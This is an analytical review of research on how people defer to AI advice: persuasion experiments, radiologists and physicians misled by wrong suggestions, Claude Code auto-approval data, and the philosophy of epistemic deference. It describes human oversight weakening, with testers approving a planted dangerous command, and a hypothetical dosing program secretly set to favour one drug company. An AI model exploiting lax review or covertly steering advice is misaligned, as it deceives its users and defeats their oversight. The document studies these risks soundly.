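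The advantage of the truth depended on how confident people were. For participants with a confidence of 50, it was worth only about 1 percentage point. At a confidence of 90, it was worth about 17 points, because confident people who were right became harder to persuade, while confident people who were wrong stayed almost as easy to persuade as everyone else:

| Participant's confidence | Wrong at first, and accepted the truth | Right at first, and accepted the falsehood |
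|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 82% |
| 90 | 77% | 60% |

These estimates come from a statistical model fitted to all the disagreements. They suggest that people who are right and confident often know something that helps them resist the adviser's argument, even if they can't always say what it is. Someone with no idea of the answer has nothing to compare the argument with.

True answers also had an advantage over false ones only when students had a conversation. In the third experiment, students without feedback adopted a true answer 81% of the time and a false one 48% of the time during the first four conversations. When they saw only hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation made both more persuasive, but helped true answers much more. An expert who reads a system's reasons may therefore accept more of its mistakes and still make better decisions overall.

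But the advantage is too small to offer much protection. Suppose the expert in the earlier example, who is 80% accurate and works with a 90% accurate system, accepts 77% of right arguments and 60% of wrong ones, like the more confident participants. In every 1,000 cases, she would reject about 41 of the system's right arguments and 32 of its wrong ones. Because she would reject more right arguments than wrong ones, she would do better to accept them all.

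Even this modest advantage may overstate how well people would catch a real system's errors. The chatbot in these experiments could have answered most of the questions correctly, but the researchers had it argue for wrong answers. It may argue better for answers it would have given on its own, which include its ordinary mistakes, so those mistakes may be harder to catch than the wrong answers it was assigned.

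Results from the human advisers suggest that people find it hard to make a good case for something they think is false. In the last conversation, advisers who argued for a false answer they had originally chosen won 43% of the time, compared with only 26% for those who argued for a false answer after originally choosing the true one. If the same is true of AI systems, their honest mistakes could be more persuasive than the deliberate falsehoods that researchers usually plant.

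The chatbots' concessions also contributed to the truth's advantage. Across the four experiments, the chatbots conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer. Almost half of these concessions involved a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 10. It is half that size on day 9, but the chatbot had to argue for day 5. When the researchers excluded conversations with concessions, the overall advantage of the truth fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained.

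The GPT-5 chatbot never conceded in 702 conversations. The older chatbot had conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments, excluding those on the sourdough question, which the researchers dropped before testing GPT-5. More capable systems may be better at keeping a false argument consistent, which would give a careful reader fewer contradictions to find.

Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were somewhat more accurate at first, but no better at resisting the chatbot. Those who scored higher on *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much people like effortful thinking, did resist it better. This is only weak evidence about experts, because few participants rated their knowledge as advanced, and taking a physics course is very different from reading mammograms for twenty years as a radiologist.

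### When people choose whether to ask

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to ask a chatbot for help, as people usually can with AI. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

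People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Participants who used the chatbot also became more confident, even after it gave them wrong answers.

The 79.8% figure includes some people who would have been wrong without the chatbot, and people may have consulted it mainly when they were stuck. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people the chatbot talked out of a right answer. A comparison with people who had no chatbot gives a better idea of the harm. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its advice was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when its advice was wrong.

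The results also don't show how carefully people read the answers. Someone who checks an argument and finds it convincing gives the same response as someone who copies the answer without checking. The participants who followed the chatbot more tended to trust AI more, have a lower need for cognition and score lower on tests of reasoning ability. This could mean either that they did not check the argument or that they checked it and missed the error.

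Jones and colleagues did not pay their participants for right answers, so people may have had little reason to try hard. Shaw and Nave's third study offered a reward for each correct answer and told people after each question whether they had got it right. This improved performance overall and may have partly reduced surrender, but a wrong chatbot still made people less accurate. Because the study combined payment with feedback, it can't show which helped. The remaining loss of accuracy does show that neither laziness nor ignorance of the chatbot's errors can fully explain why people follow wrong answers.

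### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

Professionals have knowledge that most of these participants lacked, and their experience sometimes protects them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they thought came from a new AI system, then gave their own grade on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had made up both the system and its suggestions.

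The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and the next 40 included the 12 wrong ones. This resembles the situation in the argument, where a good record comes before the errors. But every radiologist saw the first ten suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much, if at all, those suggestions made radiologists more likely to follow the wrong ones.

According to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, researchers varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, but the order did not affect whether physicians accepted later suggestions. Perhaps physicians don't change their opinion of an adviser much over a few cases, or perhaps they didn't know which suggestions had been correct. In the chatbot experiments, an adviser's track record made no difference without feedback.

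In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) also began by building trust. They showed nine radiologists five examples of a commercial AI system correctly finding an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a brain artery. The radiologists then examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without the system, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the system had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

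The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists graded correctly in one experiment and, in the other, how often they rated a harmless spot on a brain scan as certainly not an aneurysm.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
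| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

With the mammograms, moderate experience gave almost no protection, and long experience gave only partial protection. With the brain scans, false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced radiologists but had no overall effect on the very experienced ones.

The task may explain some of the difference. An experienced radiologist can check advice about a brain scan directly, by looking at the marked spot and recognising a harmless loop. A BI-RADS grade is a more subjective judgment, and a grade that is slightly off can look reasonable. The brain scan experiment also had only three radiologists at each level of experience, so it could have missed moderate effects. The 11 inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were close to beginners, and had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

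The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the danger in normal work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher rate than that of real systems, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. The figures also compare wrong suggestions only with right ones. Radiologists working without suggestions might have graded fewer than 80% correctly. If so, the wrong suggestions did less damage than the table implies.

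Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI system or from a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so the problem is not specific to AI. Physicians who defer to AI may be treating it like a respected colleague.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another experiment in the review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. When the system missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The system gave no argument for them to check, and nothing prompted them to look again, as is also the case when an expert and a system make the same error.

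### A trial with a language model's advice

Radiologists in these experiments saw a grade or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that comes closer to testing how professionals handle a fluent wrong argument. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six fictional cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's diagnostic recommendations and their normal reference sources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

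About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

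These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only the other three, the unadjusted drop in those cases was about twice as large, or 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Physicians would then have got about 62% of those cases right despite the wrong recommendation. That is much better than if they had all accepted the advice, though some of them didn't consult the recommendations.

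The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the difference may reflect that help rather than harm from the errors. A third group without any advice would have shown how many right answers the physicians gave up. The trial also didn't establish a record of accurate advice before introducing the errors, so it shows that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but not that an adviser's past accuracy makes this more likely.

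All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They were still susceptible to wrong advice, but Sánchez notes that without an untrained group, nobody can say how much the course helped. The trial varied the advice and not the physicians' seniority, so it is better evidence about the limits of training than about whether experience protects people.

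The form of the argument may matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with different kinds of language-model output. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Specialists may be able to use a model's reasons to find errors, whereas the students mostly found the reasons persuasive. The comparison is limited, though, because the radiologists' model was meant to explain a diagnosis and the students' chatbot was meant to win an argument.

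## Have professionals moved from distrust to acceptance?

If blanket distrust turns into uncritical acceptance, an expert who once rejected right and wrong advice alike should later accept both. The experiments on wrong advice tested each radiologist or physician over a short period, so they can't show whether any of these experts used to distrust AI.

### What a study would have to measure

A rise in acceptance is not enough, because acceptance can rise for several reasons. Suppose the doctors in a hospital department accept 20% of the AI recommendations that contradict them, and a year later they accept 50%. Any of these changes would produce that increase:

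| What changed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doctor became more willing to accept advice | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| Half the doctors left, and their replacements accept 80% of all advice | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| The system improved, and the doctors stayed the same | 60% → 60% | 10% → 10% | 20% → 50% |

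In the last row, the system was right in 20% of its disagreements with the doctors at first and in 80% a year later. The doctors accepted more advice only because more of it was right. A researcher needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice to rule out this explanation. She also has to follow the same doctors over time to rule out a change of staff.

A convincing study would therefore test the same experts before and after they learned of a system's good record. Researchers would have to plant errors in archived cases, because planting them in live ones would endanger patients. With 20 wrong recommendations in each test, the share an expert accepted could differ by 15 points between tests by chance, but a rise from 10% to 80% would be too large to explain that way. Researchers would also need a comparison group that used the system without learning its record, to tell whether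 learning the record caused the change. They could log whether each expert opened the system's reasons to see whether she had begun to check them.

No study that does all this has turned up, though one may exist. Most research on AI-assisted decisions measures effects within a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. Researchers who look at longer use have mostly asked how trust and reliance develop, not whether people can still reason well without the system.

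### Logistics professionals who trust an imperfect system

The field study closest to the question is *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), in which Kahr and colleagues studied logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system. According to de Jong, the professionals came to trust the system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their long-term trust seemed to depend on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own interpersonal values.

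So trust in an AI system can grow among working experts who know that it makes mistakes. This doesn't show whether they could identify the mistakes. A planner who knows that a system handles public holidays badly can override it on those days and accept its other plans, but knowing only that it is sometimes wrong wouldn't tell them which plans to check. Growing trust also doesn't show that the experts began by rejecting all of the system's advice or ended by accepting all of it.

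If trust depends on more than performance, a favourable audit is less likely to persuade a distrustful expert to accept an AI system immediately. She might also want to understand how the system works and see it behave consistently, and both take time.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Much larger samples are available for programmers. The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, which writes code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. They could also interrupt the agent during a turn, which is the stretch of work between starting and stopping.

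| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Auto-approval rose gradually, which Anthropic interprets as trust building steadily. The rise could mean that experienced users, who used to look at every action, now check only a few. Anthropic favours the explanation that they choose better what to check. They let routine work go ahead, watch what the agent is doing, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users would not interrupt more often if they had stopped paying attention.

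But interruptions can become more common even if users stop the agent less often overall. A user who reviews each action can block a bad one by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. If each turn involves ten permission requests and she refuses 3% of them at random, she will refuse at least one in about 26% of turns (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If she also independently interrupts 5% of turns, she stops the agent in about 30% of turns. After she turns on auto-approval, she can only interrupt. Her interruptions could then rise from 5% to 9% of turns even though the share of turns in which she stops the agent fell from about 30% to 9%.

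Users also interrupt for reasons other than spotting a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

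To choose between the readings, researchers would need to know how often the agent went wrong and how many of those errors users caught. Two programmers could both have an interruption rate of 9% and catch very different numbers of errors. If the agent goes wrong in 100 of 1,000 turns and each programmer interrupts 90 turns, one might stop 70 of the faulty turns while the other, interrupting at random, stops about nine.

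It is unclear how many individual users changed their habits. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 80 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, then without anyone changing their habits, the auto-approval rate is 20% among all new users and 40% among those who reach 750 sessions.

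New users can also shift the averages. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in a more varied group.

Better systems may explain some of the extra reliance. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent made fewer mistakes, its users had less to correct. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate doesn't show how many of the remaining failures the staff noticed.

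Anthropic also has evidence that better models are only part of the explanation. Between October and January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Users were probably becoming more willing to leave the agent alone, or were giving it more ambitious work.

These users may also have had less need to approve each step than other professionals would. Programmers can catch some errors by testing code before they release it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A doctor who stopped reviewing each recommendation might have no later test that would catch a mistake.

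### How much checking manual approval involves

Turning on auto-approval removes a safeguard only if the user was reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may have been saving their attention for the decisions that mattered, although people also reject plans when they want something else.

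Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Testers seem to have become less vigilant during a run of harmless requests, but each saw only one dangerous command. The drop therefore comes from comparing different people, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

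The testers had no known history of distrusting AI, but their behaviour shows that someone whose approval is required at every step can still accept nearly everything. A programmer who switches to auto-approval after months of accepting nearly everything gives up less oversight than it seems. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default, so later figures for auto-approval will be weaker evidence of users' trust.

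### What developers say they trust

Usage data record what people do but not what they believe. For beliefs, the largest recent source is an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about trusting AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
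| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Few developers therefore report either blanket distrust or near-total acceptance. Yet Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. They mainly use AI where they can judge the results, with 67% generating code in areas they know well and only 20% using AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

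This pattern fits the idea that professionals rely on AI selectively. But "when I can easily verify it" only means that people could check, and the survey did not test whether they did. The paid testers could have read the dangerous command before approving it, but most approved it anyway.

Stack Overflow says that more than 87% of developers now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. This doesn't show that distrust suddenly collapsed, because the 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can verify the result. The 2025 figures concerned the accuracy of AI tools, which 46% of developers distrusted and 33% trusted, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). A developer who tests everything AI produces because she doubts its accuracy could have been among the distrustful in 2025 and among the 87% in 2026 without changing her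 mind.

In the preceding years, developers used AI tools more but trusted them less. The share using them grew from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Over roughly the same period, trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to about 30%. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of solutions that were almost right, so many of them were evidently finding errors. Rising use is therefore not evidence that distrust has faded.

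The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. That could leave out some of the developers who rely on AI most, because people who have stopped visiting the site are less likely to see the invitation. In the 2026 results, 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions.

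### Doctors who say they would never simply adopt an answer

Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German doctors who were training in general practice (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Fifteen said they used AI at least several times a week, most often to suggest diagnoses they might have missed. Fourteen said the decision remained with the physician. One of them said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it."

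Twelve of the trainees said they compared the AI's answers with guidelines or standard reference works, and nine said they judged them against their own medical knowledge. Twelve trainees had come across false or contradictory information from the AI, including invented references. They were still using the tools despite these errors.

Some of what the trainees described was less like checking. The trainee who would never simply adopt an AI's answer also reported dismissing it as nonsense when it conflicted with prior knowledge. This could be sound judgment or reluctance to be corrected, depending on who was right. Nine trainees used AI to confirm an assessment they had already made, and nine recognised that it could create a false sense of security.

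Three trainees recalled cases in which an AI answer had nearly influenced them too much. Seven thought general practitioners were especially open to influence, partly because they often work without a colleague nearby to consult. One said that accepting an answer is more tempting when you don't know it yourself. These doctors were aware of the danger, but AI-trained physicians who were also aware of it made worse diagnoses when they received flawed advice.

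The interviews don't show a move from distrust to acceptance. Dreher and colleagues spoke to each doctor once, and nobody had measured how the doctors treated AI advice earlier in their training. All 17 already used AI, and they had volunteered from a group of 48, so doctors who refuse to use it may have stayed away. They could also report only the near misses they had noticed, and a doctor who accepted a wrong answer and never found out would remember it as a time when AI had helped.

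## When deferring to a more accurate adviser is reasonable

Accepting nearly everything an AI system recommends can be reasonable. If the pharmacist's software is right more often than she is, her patients may do best when she enters its doses unchanged. In that case, her real mistake may have been ignoring the software for six years. Several philosophers defend this kind of deference to human experts, and much of their argument also applies to software.

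### Knowledge that depends on other people's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable, so it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself.

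Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper whose 99 authors measured 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No one could have done it all alone, and many contributors to such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

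The pharmacist also relies on drug trials she has never examined. But Hardwig's layperson defers because he can't assess the expert's reasons and may not even understand them. The pharmacist can do both, so she needs to know whether her own checking would improve the results.

### Why second-guessing a better adviser can lower accuracy

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski in effect defends source-based judgment as a principle. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons rather than adding to them. This *preemption* view also implies that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite.

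The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the pharmacist and the software each judge whether a prescribed dose is safe. She is right 90% of the time, the software is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they disagree on 116 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and the software is right on 98 of those. She gets 900 right if she always keeps her own answer, 940 if she gives the software extra weight and ends up siding with it in a random half of the disagreements, and 980 if she always sides with it.

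Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a similar result that Zagzebski cites. When a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, so they are right in only 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose the more frequent colour and are right in 75% of cases.

Raz's argument depends only on the adviser's accuracy, and would apply equally to a laboratory instrument. It can therefore apply to a highly accurate AI system even if, as *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues, such a system lacks genuine expertise. Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using signal detection theory. In their model, being more willing to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person, and can reduce it when the person is better.

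The pharmacist does better than full deference only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides the software. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this condition and tests it on seven clinical studies. In these studies, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often the clinician was right among all disagreements and among those where the clinician overrode the AI.

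| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right, overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (simulated AI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Heart traces (simulated AI) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk (simulated AI) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Bowel inflammation (simulated AI) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis (simulated AI) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
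| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. Fewer than half of these overrides were right, and the clinicians would have done better by copying the AI. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest that the clinicians lost accuracy mainly by overriding the AI too often. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

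### Lackey's objection and the replies

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people with no defence against an authority who is badly wrong. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that if the doctor's word has replaced everything else the patient believes about medicine, she has no basis for finding the advice absurd. If she compares it with her other beliefs, she is weighing evidence, which preemption rules out.

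Lackey would have people treat experts as advisers whose testimony is evidence, much as jurors treat expert witnesses. She points out that a person can follow an expert every time by giving the expert's word more weight than all the other evidence. A person could do better by following the expert except when she is certain that the expert is wrong. Someone who has only ever deferred also risks what Lackey calls "epistemic catastrophe", because if she comes to reject the expert, she has little evidence of her own to rely on.

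Grundmann replies in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's field. The patient can still use logic and what she knows about other doctors, such as the fact that none of them seem to prescribe 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann accepts that a patient cut off from all other medical opinion might have no grounds to reject the advice, though with her life at stake she might need more opinions before acting on it.

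He also argues that advice can seem absurd and still be right. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the other closed door raises the player's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people don't switch.

Grundmann's version of preemption applies only under certain conditions. The most important one for a professional is that she has no reason to think she holds evidence the expert lacks. If a patient mentions a herbal remedy that isn't in the hospital's records, the pharmacist can use that information to challenge the software's advice. The same condition explains why the best weight on a more accurate adviser's estimate is usually less than 1. When two people's errors are independent, each estimate contains some information the other lacks. If the adviser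 had already made full use of everything the judge knew, the best weight would be 1.

Lackey's exception for certainty is harder to apply than it looks because laypeople are often certain precisely because they know so little, as Hexsel points out in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Participants in the chatbot experiments were indeed often wrong when they felt sure. But Hexsel defends preemption only for laypeople facing someone who knows far more, and the pharmacist is not a layperson. Her certainty may be a good guide, and she could check by recording how often she is right when she feels certain.

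In practice the two views are fairly close. *Epistemic Deference to AI* rejects preemption for AI but still recommends deferring to a proven system by default. The exceptions are questions outside the system's tested domain, signs of bias or recurring errors, disagreement from a comparably reliable source, and evidence the system probably didn't consider. Grundmann could accept most of these exceptions. The two sides still disagree about whether the pharmacist may use her knowledge of pharmacology itself against the software's advice, and the answer depends on what kind of errors the software makes.

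### Rare errors that fall at random

Deferring is most reasonable when errors are random. In the example with 1,000 prescriptions, a pharmacist who always sides with the software gives up 18 right answers, but nothing distinguishes those cases from the others.

Suppose she follows Lackey's advice and overrides the software only when she feels certain, and that she feels certain in half of the disagreements where she is right and a tenth of those where she is wrong. Per 1,000 prescriptions, she then overrides it correctly in 9 of 18 cases and wrongly in about 10 of 98, which leaves her with about one fewer right answer than if she had always deferred. As with failed checks, false alarms outweigh the gains when a system is this accurate. The exception therefore works for glaring mistakes, where people are rarely certain but wrong, and not for ordinary doubts.

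### Errors in a kind of case the expert knows well

Suppose the software's errors cluster. Of every 1,000 prescriptions, 50 are for patients on dialysis, whose kidneys can't clear drugs normally. The software gets only 35 of those right, but it gets 945 of the other 950 right, so it is still 98% accurate. The pharmacist used to work on a kidney ward and gets 48 of the 50 right. If she defers on everything except the dialysis prescriptions, mistakes fall from 20 to 7.

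Defenders of preemption can agree with this policy, because the software is not an authority on dialysis compared with her. But that is hard to discover from the software's overall accuracy. An audit of 200 typical recommendations would include about ten for dialysis patients, with three errors, and 190 for other patients, with one error, for a total of 196 correct. Lackey has the stronger argument here, because if nobody breaks the results down by type of patient, only the pharmacist's knowledge of kidneys and drugs can alert her to the problem, and preemption requires her to set that knowledge aside.

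The clinical studies offer some evidence that experts can recognise when a real AI system is wrong. When clinicians overrode the two real systems, they were right far more often than in disagreements generally (83% against 52%, and 79% against 58%). With the simulated systems, they were right only slightly more often. Perhaps the real systems' errors were easier to recognise than the simulated ones. However, the studies also covered different tasks, and the X-ray study used only 12 images.

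### A system set up to promote a conclusion

Suppose instead the software's supplier has a deal with a drug company and has set the software to favour that company's products whenever it can do so plausibly. Its advice on everything else is honest, so its good record is genuine.

Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. He adds that bias matters less among equals, who can test each other's arguments. The pharmacist can therefore partly protect herself by reading the adviser's reasons, but this may not be enough. In the chatbot experiments, knowing that the chatbot had a good record made its false arguments more persuasive.

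Lackey developed this kind of objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. Hexsel describes one of Lackey's examples, a gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients. If such a doctor assures a patient that his conduct is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority really believes, and a liar doesn't believe what he says. A patient who has already seen misconduct also has good reason to doubt the doctor's assurance.

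This reply works less well for the software. It explains why deference would be unjustified, but the pharmacist sees no misconduct that could make her suspicious. The software's record may also be a poor guide to its future advice, because the supplier can change its instructions overnight.

The best evidence of promotion is a pattern across many cases. Suppose the 20 errors in 1,000 prescriptions involve five equally popular drug companies. Without promotion, about four errors would favour each company, so if 14 favour the same one, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But this comparison requires knowing which 20 recommendations were wrong.

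### Why a track record depends on continued checking

Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The pharmacist trusts the software because of the audit, and the audit is worth trusting only if the auditors had a way of finding the right doses. Suppose they compared the software's doses with the ones the pharmacists entered. Once every pharmacist enters the software's dose unchanged, the two will always match, however bad the software becomes.

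Each pharmacist may therefore be right to defer while the others are still checking, but if they all defer, they no longer collect the evidence that justified deferring. The old record covers only an earlier version of the software and an earlier mix of patients. Lackey's catastrophe could then affect a whole hospital. If the software failed after everyone had accepted its advice for ten years, there might be nobody left with recent practice at working out doses.

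Grundmann considers the related worry that philosophy would suffer if every philosopher deferred to whichever colleague was slightly more reliable. Part of his answer is that what a person should believe can differ from what is useful for inquiry. The pharmacist can likewise believe that the software's dose is probably right and still work out her own for the audit.

The checking need not be extensive. If independent checkers examine 50 random recommendations a month, they have about a 2% chance of finding four or more errors when the software is still 98% accurate, and about a 75% chance when its accuracy has dropped to 90%. A few people can do this for everyone. Hardwig describes a similar practice in science, where researchers repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems suspicious.

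However, the checkers must reach their own answers before they see the software's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on questions where an AI model had low confidence. When the model's answer was wrong, people who saw it adopted it more than half the time. Checkers influenced in this way would count some of the software's errors as correct answers.

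### What deference requires

A good record justifies deference only in cases like the ones it covers. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) similarly argues that a person can have expertise in a field without having authority on a particular question in it. The number of similar cases matters too. Ten correct recommendations for dialysis patients would be weak evidence, because software that was right only 80% of the time would get all ten right about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

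The errors must also follow no pattern that the expert could use. If they cluster in one type of patient or favour one company, she should stop deferring in those cases but can continue elsewhere. *Epistemic Deference to AI* concludes that few current systems meet its standards, which include continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. According to the paper, narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical testing.

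High stakes count against deference only if the software's errors do more harm than the pharmacist's, since hers can kill patients too. In the example with random errors, when the two disagree, the software is right about 5.4 times as often as she is (98 to 18). She should defer unless wrongly following the software would do more than 5.4 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. If the software says that a dose is safe and she thinks it could be fatal, wrongly giving it could easily do that much more harm than wrongly withholding it, which may only delay treatment by an hour.

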